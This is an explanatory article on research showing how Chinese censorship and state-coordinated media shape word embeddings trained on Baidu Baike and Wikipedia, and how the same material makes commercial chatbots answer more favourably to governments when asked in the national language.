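# How Chinese censorship shapes AI language models: research from UC San Diego's China Data Lab

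## What is the China Data Lab, and how can censorship reach a language model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Governments influence what that text contains. The Chinese government blocks foreign websites, holds platforms responsible for what their users post and scripts some of the news, so software that learns from Chinese text learns from text shaped by these controls. Two political scientists, Margaret Roberts and Eddie Yang, began to study the consequences at the University of California San Diego (UC San Diego), where Roberts co-directs a research group called the China Data Lab. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found that software learns different associations for words like "democracy" from a censored Chinese encyclopedia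 than from Chinese-language Wikipedia. In 2026 they and five colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that state-controlled media also influence the answers of commercial chatbots.

### The lab and its people

The 21st Century China Center, part of UC San Diego's School of Global Policy and Strategy, set up the China Data Lab to use data to test what scholars believe about China. The center's *Members* page lists Roberts and the economist Ruixue Jia as the lab's co-directors, and Victor Shih as the center's director.

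Much of the China Data Lab's output is material for other researchers, such as biographical records of the Chinese Communist Party's elite and a collection of tweets about China by members of the US Congress. The lab also runs *China from the Ground Up*, a series of online opinion surveys in China that has reached 21 waves since 2019, with around 1,000 respondents in each. It warns that these respondents are urban internet users, and that some may give the answers they think the regime prefers. AI developers who work with Chinese text face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because people who expect to get in trouble for speaking honestly leave a misleading record.

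AI is a small part of the lab's program. The six headings of the China Data Lab's *Research Themes* include media and censorship as well as innovation and technology, but not AI. Only one survey wave, in 2023, had AI as a named subject, specifically its use in public services. It is more accurate to call the papers on censorship and AI work by scholars linked to the lab than strictly lab publications. Yang and Roberts listed UC San Diego as their affiliation on the 2021 paper and did not name the lab. Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the *Nature* paper has authors at five universities. The team's own summary, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, links two of the seven authors, Roberts and postdoctoral researcher Yin Yuan, to the lab.

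Roberts trained in political science and statistics, and she uses large collections of online text to identify what Chinese censors remove and what propagandists add. Yang was a doctoral student at UC San Diego in 2021, and the China Data Lab's *People* page lists him among its student researchers. He is now an assistant professor at Purdue University.

### How a model learns from its corpus

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text in a passage, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Developers then tune the model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Pretraining doesn't check whether a sentence is true or who ordered its publication. Each repetition of a phrase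 adjusts the model toward producing it, so wording that appears on thousands of pages has a large influence, and the model learns nothing from pretraining about an event that nobody was able to write about.

The 2021 paper dealt with an older and simpler tool, the word embedding. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, which work like coordinates on a map. The software sets the coordinates so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. In Yang and Roberts's example, "purse" should be near "handbag" and far from "airplane". A cruder method only records which words a text contains, so every word is equally far from every other.

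Embeddings matter outside research because people reuse them. Training on a large corpus is expensive, so companies and research groups publish ready-made sets for anyone to download. Facebook, for example, has released embeddings in 294 languages built from Wikipedia, a popular source because it is large, open and covers many subjects. A firm that wants to sort news headlines into positive and negative ones (a typical "downstream task", or practical use of embeddings) can start from one of these sets and add a modest number of its own examples. Its system then inherits associations from Wikipedia, possibly without anyone at the firm having examined the text. LLMs are far larger and more capable than embeddings, but they depend on their corpus in the same basic way.

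### What censors do to a corpus

A state can remove text or add it. Yang and Roberts list the blocking of websites, the deletion of individual messages, propaganda, and self-censorship caused by intimidation and law. Review before publication is another method, which the main Chinese online encyclopedia applies to every edit.

The timing of these measures affects what a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can save. A crawler may copy a page before it is deleted, but review before publication leaves no public copy to save. With self-censorship, the writer never writes the sentence, and nothing shows that it is missing. Private companies do much of this work for the state. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Nathan Law, 2026) describes a system that spans the public and private domains and now draws on powerful AI.

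Yang's later work emphasizes self-censorship. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that citizens who behave strategically under repression leave less useful information in the data, so the more a government represses, the less its AI can learn about the people it wants to control. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts use the term more broadly to include how data from democracies help train AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

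Roberts had already offered a general account of why censorship works in her 2018 book *Censored*. She starts from the observation that anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country, can reach sites blocked in China, yet few people there bother. She explains this with three mechanisms, which she calls fear, friction and flooding.

Fear deters people from writing or reading something because they expect punishment. It works only if people know about the threat, and the state directs it mainly at those with an audience, such as journalists and activists. Friction makes information take more time, money or effort to reach. Blocked sites, slow pages and posts that no longer turn up in a search all create friction. Roberts likens it to a tax that people can pay, but most do not care enough about politics on an ordinary day to do so, and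 many never notice that anyone has interfered. Flooding distracts from other accounts or buries them by putting out a large amount of material, such as the same official story in many newspapers at once.

The book is about human readers, and its categories apply unevenly to machines. Friction should do little to stop the collection of text that already exists, because a crawler in California does not get impatient and can reach Wikipedia without crossing the Great Firewall, the filtering system between the Chinese internet and the rest of the world. Flooding may well work better on a program than on a person, because a bored reader skips the tenth copy of an official article, while a corpus includes all ten unless its builders remove duplicates. Roberts told Clark and Kiderra that media control "affects what gets repeated and what is missing from a story", and both effects apply to training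 data.

Friction can still affect a corpus indirectly, by keeping people from contributing to it. The best evidence for this comes from the history of Chinese-language Wikipedia.

### The blocks of Chinese-language Wikipedia

The Chinese edition of Wikipedia opened in May 2001. The authorities first blocked it in 2004, and in October 2005 they began a block that lasted more than a year. From 2008 they mostly left the site open and filtered single pages, such as those on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. As Wikipedia moved all its traffic to HTTPS, an encrypted protocol that hides from outsiders which page a reader has opened, the censors could no longer filter single pages and had to block the whole site or none of it. On May 19, 2015 they blocked the entire Chinese edition, and in April 2019 they extended the block to all languages.

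Because the 2015 block was sudden, Jennifer Pan and Roberts could estimate how many readers it cut off. Page views of the Chinese edition fell by more than a third that day, from 664,694 between 2 and 3 p.m. to 421,663 between 4 and 5 p.m., when the block was in place. The loss over a whole day was around 3 million page views. Pan and Roberts also found that mainland readers had tended to look up entertainment and science on purpose, and to come across politics and history by accident, often through links from the homepage. VPNs restored little of this access, because few mainland users have one and the block did not lead more people to look for one.

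To show that losing readers also reduces how much gets written, Yang and Roberts rely on Zhang and Zhu's study of the 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia. Zhang and Zhu found that contributions fell among the mainland users who were blocked and also among users elsewhere who still had access. Those users had less reason to write for a smaller audience. This finding matters for training data because it means a government can reduce how much people in other countries write, even on a site it does not control. However, the encyclopedia was still young in 2005, and the effect may not have been as strong ten years later.

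Chinese-language Wikipedia has kept growing, from roughly 700,000 articles in 2013 to about 1.57 million in November 2026, though the block seems to have slowed its growth and changed who writes it. In a 2010–11 survey, well before the full block, mainland users made only 17.7% of edits, compared with 37.8% from Taiwan and 26.2% from Hong Kong. The edition is therefore a poor guide to what mainland Chinese people would write without censorship. It also faces political pressure. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned seven editors and cut back the powers of 12 mainland administrators because it feared infiltration.

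### Baidu Baike

Baidu, the company behind China's dominant search engine, launched its own encyclopedia in April 2006, during the long block of Wikipedia that had begun the previous October. Baidu Baike looks much like Wikipedia and is also written by volunteers, but it reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register under their real names, while Wikipedia posts edits at once and lets editors stay anonymous. Baidu Baike accepts only government media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the newspaper *People's Daily*, as sources on national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military. In Roberts's terms, the real-name rule works through fear, and the source rule lets official wording flood the entries on topics that matter most to the state.

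Some subjects have no entry at all, although they have pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts name the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square), the Democracy Wall (where Beijing residents put up political posters in the late 1970s), and the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi.

It is hard to say how much of this is state censorship. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike and a rival, Hudong, on 5,143 keywords, a mixture of sensitive and popular topics. Baidu Baike returned a suitable article for 3,600 of them. Some of the gaps look suspicious. Wikipedia's article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei ran to more than 20,000 characters and Baidu's to about 2,000, even though the median Baidu article in the sample was longer (9,029 characters against 4,207). But Citizen Lab pointed out that the government,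 the company or the users, at least, could be responsible for a missing, short or locked article. A company may cut more than any official has asked for, to be safe, and readers in Taiwan may care more about a subject than readers in Shanghai.

Yang and Roberts concede that nobody can settle the matter without an internal list from Baidu. But when they tried to create entries on "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi", the site automatically returned an error. That rules out lack of interest as the reason those two entries are missing, though it leaves open whether an official or a cautious employee had put the words on a list. Either way, a language model trained on the site doesn't learn about the event from it. Who is responsible still matters for Yang and Roberts' argument, because they want to make a claim about *government* censorship.

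Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, is also far larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia, and its lead has grown. In 2013 it had over 5 million articles, some seven times as many as Wikipedia. By October 2019 it had more than 16 million, or 16 times as many, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Baidu built an encyclopedia with 16 times more Chinese entries*. Baidu now claims more than 30 million, about 19 times as many. Baike's homepage also drew nearly 295 million visits in one month of 2024, compared with 67.9 million for the homepage of Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu closes Wikipedia-like app as focus shifts to generative AI*.

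Baidu Baike attracts AI developers because it is large. Yang and Roberts noted in 2021 that leading researchers in Chinese language technology were increasingly using it, and that embeddings trained on it did better on certain tasks. Developers can therefore prefer the censored source without having a political motive.

Even so, the number of entries in an encyclopedia is a poor guide to how much of it ends up in a particular corpus. CulturaX is an open multilingual training corpus derived from Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages. Figures on the *Nature* team's project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, imply that Baidu's share of the Chinese text in CulturaX is only about two and a half times that of Chinese-language Wikipedia. Jiang also reported, in *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content*, that on August 8, 2024,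 amid rising demand for AI training data, Baidu Baike blocked the crawlers of Google and Microsoft's Bing by changing the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit.

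## Does a model trained on a censored encyclopedia treat political words differently?

A model trained on a censored encyclopedia does largely treat political words differently, although the difference is smaller in better software. Yang and Roberts found that words for freedom and democracy are more closely associated with words like "turmoil" in embeddings trained on Baidu Baike than in embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, while words for the Communist Party are more closely associated with words like "stability". They then built programs on these embeddings to judge the tone of news headlines, and the programs made different mistakes on political subjects. Showing that censorship caused these differences is much harder, because the two encyclopedias differ in other ways.

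Yang and Roberts's 2021 paper uses three sets of Chinese word embeddings that Li, Zhao and colleagues publicly released with their 2018 paper, *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations*. One set was trained on Baidu Baike, one on Chinese-language Wikipedia and one on the *People's Daily*, which serves as a benchmark for official language. All three come from Word2Vec, an algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers, 300 in this case, and adjusts them until they are good at predicting the words around it. Li and colleagues also converted the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong into the simplified characters used on the mainland, so the script cannot explain any difference between the embeddings. The amount of text might, since the Baidu Baike corpus had 745 million tokens (roughly, words), the *People's Daily* 668 million and Wikipedia 223 million.

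### The words

The comparison covers ten categories. Four are ideas and practices that the Party discourages: freedom, democracy, elections and collective action (such as protests and petitions). Two are forms of control: surveillance and "social control" (policing and the prevention of unrest). The other four are the Party itself, its leaders, the people it denounces, and events in its history. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to be less favorable than Wikipedia to the four discouraged ideas and to the denounced people, and more favorable to the other five categories.

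Researchers who choose their own words can unintentionally favor the result they hope for. To limit this, three Chinese speakers agreed on a representative word, such as "election", for most categories before the analysis. The team then took the 50 words nearest to each one in each encyclopedia's embeddings and kept synonyms and more specific terms, but dropped words tied to one setting, such as "Japanese Diet". For historical events and denounced people, the team listed names instead.

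The resulting lists are a bit untidy. The "freedom" list includes "free market" and "free competition" as well as "freedom of speech". The 21 entries for denounced people include the dissidents Liu Xiaobo and Wei Jingsheng, but also two former presidents of Taiwan, the Gang of Four (senior radicals whom the Party blamed for the Cultural Revolution) and the Dalai Lama, listed under two names. "Dissidents" is therefore a convenient but inaccurate label for this group.

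For the test, Yang and Roberts also used two sets of clearly positive or negative words, which they call attribute words. The "propaganda" set has 16 positive words about stability and prosperity and 16 negative ones about chaos and decline, because the Party presents its own system as stable and Western democracy as chaotic. The "evaluative" set comes from a general Chinese sentiment dictionary. It is much longer but also noisier; for example, its negative words include "strayed livestock".

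### How the association test works

The method adapts the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues introduced in 2017 to detect racial and gender stereotypes. The test uses cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them, when those vectors are drawn as arrows. It equals the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

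Each target word then gets an association score:

*s* = average similarity to the positive words − average similarity to the negative words

The original test compares two groups of words within one embedding, for example flowers and insects. Yang and Roberts instead compare the same words across two embeddings. For each category they calculate an effect size:

*d* = (average *s* in Baidu Baike − average *s* in Wikipedia) ÷ standard deviation of all the *s* values

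A negative *d* means Baidu Baike is less favorable than Wikipedia. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

This example uses invented numbers, with one positive word, "stability", and one negative word, "chaos". In Baidu Baike, "democracy" has a similarity of 0.20 to "stability" and 0.30 to "chaos", so it scores −0.10, and "election" scores −0.04. In Wikipedia, "democracy" scores +0.08 and "election" scores +0.02. The average is −0.07 for Baidu Baike and +0.05 for Wikipedia, a gap of −0.12. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.067, gives an effect size of about −1.8.

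A permutation test checks whether chance could explain such a gap. It repeatedly shuffles which encyclopedia each score belongs to. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large in the expected direction. With only two words, there are too few ways to shuffle the scores for any gap to be convincing, which is one reason to use longer lists.

Word2Vec starts from random numbers, so two separately trained embeddings have no axes in common. If one cloud of words lies further from the origin, the angles between its words are also smaller, even when the words have the same relative positions. Before the analysis, Yang and Roberts therefore center each embedding on the origin and give every dimension the same spread. They also keep only words that appear in both vocabularies, which removes six target words from the comparison of the encyclopedias. The drawback is that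 a name drops out of the study if censors remove it so thoroughly that it has no vector.

### What the associations showed

With the propaganda words, the effect sizes were −0.62 for freedom, −0.50 for democracy and +1.05 for the Communist Party, all in the expected direction. The *People's Daily* embeddings differed from Wikipedia's in the same direction, with effect sizes of +1.39 for the Party and +1.51 for its leaders.

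The results for the evaluative words were less clear. Freedom scored 0.06, which is no real difference. Baidu Baike may present freedom as disorderly but not as bad, which would fit the Party's own message. But part of the −0.62 may come from how the two encyclopedias write about economics, because the propaganda set includes terms for development and recession, and the freedom list includes "free market".

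The prediction about denounced people failed more clearly. With the evaluative words their effect size was +0.50, so Baidu Baike looked more favorable to them than Wikipedia did. Yang and Roberts think censorship itself is the likely reason, because it leaves Baidu Baike with so little text about these people that their vectors have no strong relationship with either list. They counted the pages that link to each of 18 denounced figures and found more on Wikipedia for two thirds of them, even though Wikipedia is by far the smaller site. The explanation is plausible. An encyclopedia that covers a dissident's arrest and imprisonment puts the name next to unpleasant words, and one that omits the story does not, which can make it look more favorable to the dissident. If so, a favorable score may reflect only thin coverage.

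The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, proved that WEAT's effect size always lies between −2 and 2 and grows when the scores within each group are more alike, which is why a gap of only 0.12 in the invented example came out close to the maximum. They conclude that the test can confirm a bias but cannot measure how large it is. They also proved that a single word's score is not comparable between models, because its possible range depends on how far apart the positive and negative words lie in each one. Yang and Roberts make this comparison, though standardizing the vectors should reduce the problem without removing it. If the positive and negative words lie further apart in Baidu Baike's embeddings, every score there moves further from zero, which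 alone would make an already negative "freedom" more negative and an already positive "Communist Party" more positive.

Word frequency can also skew the results. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, ran the test on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Areas whose tweets linked Black names with unpleasant words also showed more implicit racial bias, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often those names appeared. Embeddings tend to put rare words near negative ones and common words near positive ones. If Baidu Baike mentions Party leaders more often than Wikipedia does, relative to its size, that alone could make the leaders look well regarded. However, the same mechanism should make rarely mentioned dissidents look bad, and in Baidu Baike they looked good, so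 frequency does not explain the whole pattern. Frequency is also partly political, since a state that fills the media with its leaders' names makes those names common.

### Do such associations matter in practice?

Bias in the embeddings may not affect the programs built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with gender bias and bias against migrants. They made embeddings more or less biased, built programs on them in English and Spanish, and checked whether the programs' bias rose and fell with the WEAT score. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation.

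Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, partly rebutted the earlier findings. The word lists in those experiments often measured a different bias (boys and mathematics, say) from the one measured in the program (men and medicine). When Katô and Miyao matched the two, WEAT scores correlated strongly, at 0.83 to 0.91, with bias in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. For hate-speech detectors, the correlation stayed weak or absent. Judging the tone of a headline is more like detecting hate speech, because both depend on a whole text rather than a link between two words.

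Research on newer models has not settled the question. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence on pretrained language models as mixed, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that an association in a model may not determine its answer when better evidence is available. However, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports a link in models that connect images with text.

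Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe human texts. They advise anyone who cares about a program to test the program itself, as Yang and Roberts also did.

### The headline test

The researchers imagined a developer who wants software to sort news headlines by tone. For training, they drew 5,000 headlines at random from a standard Chinese dataset, and native speakers labeled each as positive, negative or neutral. For testing, they collected about 12,600 headlines from Google News in the summer of 2020, each containing at least one of the political target words, and labeled them by the same rules. The main analysis leaves out neutral headlines, which are harder to label consistently, so the training set shrinks to 2,642 headlines.

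Yang and Roberts represented each headline by the vectors of its words. They trained three kinds of classifier: Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method; a support vector machine, which finds the best boundary between two groups; and TextCNN, a small neural network and the most accurate of the three. Only the embeddings differed between versions of each classifier, so any difference in output had to come from them.

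Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two encyclopedias. TextCNN got 82.84% of the test headlines right with one encyclopedia's embeddings and 81.60% with the other's. On ordinary headlines held back from the training set, it reached 90.29% with Baidu Baike, 89.65% with Wikipedia and 92.64% with the *People's Daily*, so a developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary headlines would choose the Party's newspaper.

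The mistakes differed by topic. On headlines about freedom, the Baidu Baike version of Naive Bayes was less favorable than the Wikipedia version by 0.13 on the paper's scale. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human coders and the Wikipedia version labeled it positive, while the Baidu Baike version labeled it negative. The Wikipedia version also made errors, such as giving a positive label to a headline about whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" in the West, which the human coders had labeled negative.

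With TextCNN, the gap on freedom was only −0.04, and it shrank further when Yang and Roberts put the neutral headlines back in. The table shows that version's results for all ten categories. Negative numbers mean Baidu Baike's embeddings led to less favorable labels than Wikipedia's, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Category | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
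| Freedom | −0.11* | −0.06* | −0.03 |
| Democracy | −0.08* | −0.04* | −0.02 |
| Elections | −0.09* | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Collective action | −0.10* | −0.06* | 0.00 |
| Denounced people | −0.05* | −0.01 | 0.03* |
| Social control | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03* |
| Surveillance | −0.06* | −0.05* | 0.01 |
| Communist Party | 0.05* | 0.03* | 0.04* |
| Historical events | −0.04* | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Party leaders | 0.08* | 0.07* | 0.08* |

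The paper describes its conclusions as largely intact in this version, which is fair for Naive Bayes but too generous for TextCNN, where none of the four discouraged ideas shows a significant difference. The lean toward the Party and its leaders is about the same in all three classifiers, so it is the sturdier finding, while the hostility to democratic ideas depends a good deal on the classifier. A network that learns more from its labeled examples may depend less on the embeddings for a word like "freedom", which appears in all sorts of headlines. But this would not explain why the support vector machine, which is no more accurate than Naive Bayes here, also shows smaller gaps.

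### Is the difference due to censorship?

The headline test traces the differences to the embeddings, and so to the encyclopedias, but no further. Yang and Roberts treat Chinese-language Wikipedia as the closest available approximation of an uncensored Baidu Baike. There is a reasonable case for this, since both are general encyclopedias written by volunteers in the same language, and Baidu Baike grew as a substitute for the blocked Wikipedia.

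Wikipedia is the nearest comparison to Baidu Baike, but the two differ in more than censorship. Wikipedia's smaller corpus produces less accurate word vectors, particularly on the subjects that matter here. When Li and colleagues tested the embeddings on analogy questions ("king is to man as queen is to what?"), the Wikipedia set solved 7.9% of those about people and 12.5% of those about history, compared with 22.3% and 34.5% for Baidu Baike. Most of Wikipedia's edits also came from outside the mainland, and people in Taipei and Shenyang might well describe elections differently even without censorship. According to Fast Company Middle East, the investigation behind the 2021 bans found veteran editors coordinating to tilt Wikipedia toward Beijing. If their work reached the text in these embeddings, it made the two sources more alike, and the study understates the gap.

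However, authorship and censorship can't be fully separated as explanations, because censorship affects who writes each encyclopedia. Mainland writers are scarce on Wikipedia partly because the state blocked it, so a comparison that held authorship constant would remove some of the effect it was meant to measure. The paper compares an encyclopedia produced under a whole system of control, including the block, the review of edits and the caution of writers, with one produced mostly outside that system.

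A comparison with the *People's Daily* gives some support to the censorship explanation. In the main version of the headline test, the support vector machine showed no significant difference between Baidu Baike's embeddings and the newspaper's in any category. With TextCNN, the difference was significant in only two categories, freedom and denounced people, though with Naive Bayes it was significant in more. Volunteers write Baidu Baike, so its resemblance to the Party's own newspaper is striking, and Wikipedia's smaller size does not explain it. The resemblance does not show how much of the official tone came from the rules and how much from the volunteers' own beliefs.

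### What would an unbiased corpus look like?

Researchers who work on gender bias usually want a word like "nurse" to be as close to "he" as to "she", and a developer can adjust the vectors until it is. Yang and Roberts doubt that a similar correction is possible for "democracy" or "surveillance", since nobody can say how favorable a neutral embedding should be to either. Neither Wikipedia's position nor the midpoint between Wikipedia and the *People's Daily* is inherently neutral.

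Yang and Roberts suggest judging the corpus by how it was produced, and would consider it unbiased if no idea was excluded in advance. This avoids deciding what attitude to democracy is right, but it is hard to apply. A developer can measure the tone of the existing text, but needs another source that contains the missing views to find out what they are. Yang and Roberts concede that such omissions are difficult to identify and correct afterwards.

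## Does state control of the media also shape commercial chatbots?

State control of the media probably shapes commercial chatbots, at least when people question them in the country's language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies that support this, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They concede that no single study is decisive, partly because AI companies keep their training data secret. An independent test of seven models supports the same conclusion, but its results are much less consistent.

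Yang and Roberts's 2021 study examined an encyclopedia that lacked some subjects, while the later *Nature* paper mostly measures text that the state adds. Added text is easier to study because a researcher can search a corpus for copies of it.

### State text in the training data

The team drew what it calls "state-coordinated media" from two sources: 530,694 articles in party and commercial newspapers that an earlier study had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". It compared both with the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state text. Research assistants checked a sample of matches and concluded that at least 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common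 source.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched official material. The rate was close to that average for documents that mention soccer or the weather. It was higher for those that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the subjects the state cares about most, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword.

Most of these documents are web pages that mix a passage of official wording with other material, rather than reprints. Only 12% come from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Brandon Stewart, a co-author, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through "newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages" until it looks like part of the general information environment.

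State-coordinated text is much more common in the corpus than text from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but the paper's best-known figure, 41 times, needs a correction. That figure, which Good Authority and Princeton SPIA both report, counts pages on any site whose wording matches state text but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own domain, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they searched for state text, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which makes state text about 12 times more common.

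CulturaX, an open corpus, can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the team tested whether their models could recite state media. It picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the corpus. Low rates are normal in such tests because models can recite only a small part of what they were trained on.

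Many of the phrases are slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". A model could pick these up from any website that repeats them, without having seen a scripted article. The team therefore ran a harder test with three-sentence passages, chosen at random from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The team found 50 near copies across five models, 26 of them from Claude Opus. Some passages, such as Xi Jinping's condolences to Vladimir Putin after a plane fire in Moscow, are formulaic, and a model might produce something similar after reading other condolence messages. But Claude Opus also continued, word for word, a passage about training legal officials, which is hard to explain unless the text was in its training data.

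### Can such text change a model's answers?

The team could not retrain ChatGPT, so it experimented on Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had learned from very little Chinese text. It gave copies of the model additional pretraining on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, date and length
- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated documents

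Every copy then received the same English-language training in how to answer questions. GPT-4o judged their answers to 144 questions about China against those of a Llama model without the additional pretraining.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer to Chinese-language questions almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But the scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that scripting itself matters, because the two sets of articles share a language and cover roughly the same subjects but differ in the degree of state control.

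One of the questions was "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news denied it and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

Many of the general web pages come from an internet that is itself censored, so the comparison may understate the total effect of state control. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the scripted articles in a commercial model. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and the experiment added these articles after all the other pretraining. In a commercial model they would be mixed in with everything else.

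The additional training also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, matching how much each one's written text overlaps with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. The team could use this difference to test commercial models without access to their training data. If those models had learned from state media, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

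### The same questions in Chinese and English

The first version of this test used GPT-3.5 and human raters. The questions included whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a "rubber stamp". The team asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. When the question was about China, an average of 75.3% of the raters found the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable to its subject. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

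The 52.8% figure combines two groups of questions about other countries. Most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer in one group and the English-prompted answer in the other. Changing the language therefore also affects answers about other countries, but not in a consistent direction.

A larger version used 828 questions about six countries and had language models judge the answers. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was judged more favorable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was wider for the more capable model in each family. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. One weakness is that GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so a judge might share the bias it was supposed to detect.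 The team corrected for this with a sample of human ratings, and the results barely changed.

Because researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, the team repeated the test with 822 prompts from WildChat that mention Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. WildChat is a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. All the models were again more favorable in Chinese. Of the Chinese-language political requests the team examined in WildChat, half were for help writing something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore end up in writing that people hand in or publish under their own names.

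### Countries other than China

If state control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Text in a language like Turkmen comes mostly from one country, whereas Spanish text comes from many countries with different media systems. The team asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

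The less free a country's press, the more the models favored its government and institutions in the national language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language.

The team also asked about the United States and China in the same languages, to check whether some languages produce more positive answers about everything. The pattern was specific to questions about the home country. It held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

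These results are correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many ways. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage. Part of the pattern may therefore come from newspapers in free countries printing more bad news about their own governments, rather than from censorship elsewhere. A smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggests that institutions other than state media may influence a model's answers in the same way if they produce a lot of consistent text in a language.

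### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, the models it tested were nearly out of use. The team therefore reran several of the studies on models that were current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to the team's *Model Audit*, every model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries (the original 37 plus China), the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Answers thus tended strongly to be more pro-government for countries with less press freedom, but the correlation doesn't measure how large the slant is.

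The newer models also completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones. This is not surprising, since larger models generally memorize more, but part of the increase may come from a change in method. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the team told only the new models to continue the text without commentary. The team also began to look for the missing words anywhere in the answer instead of only at the start, but it did this for both old and new models.

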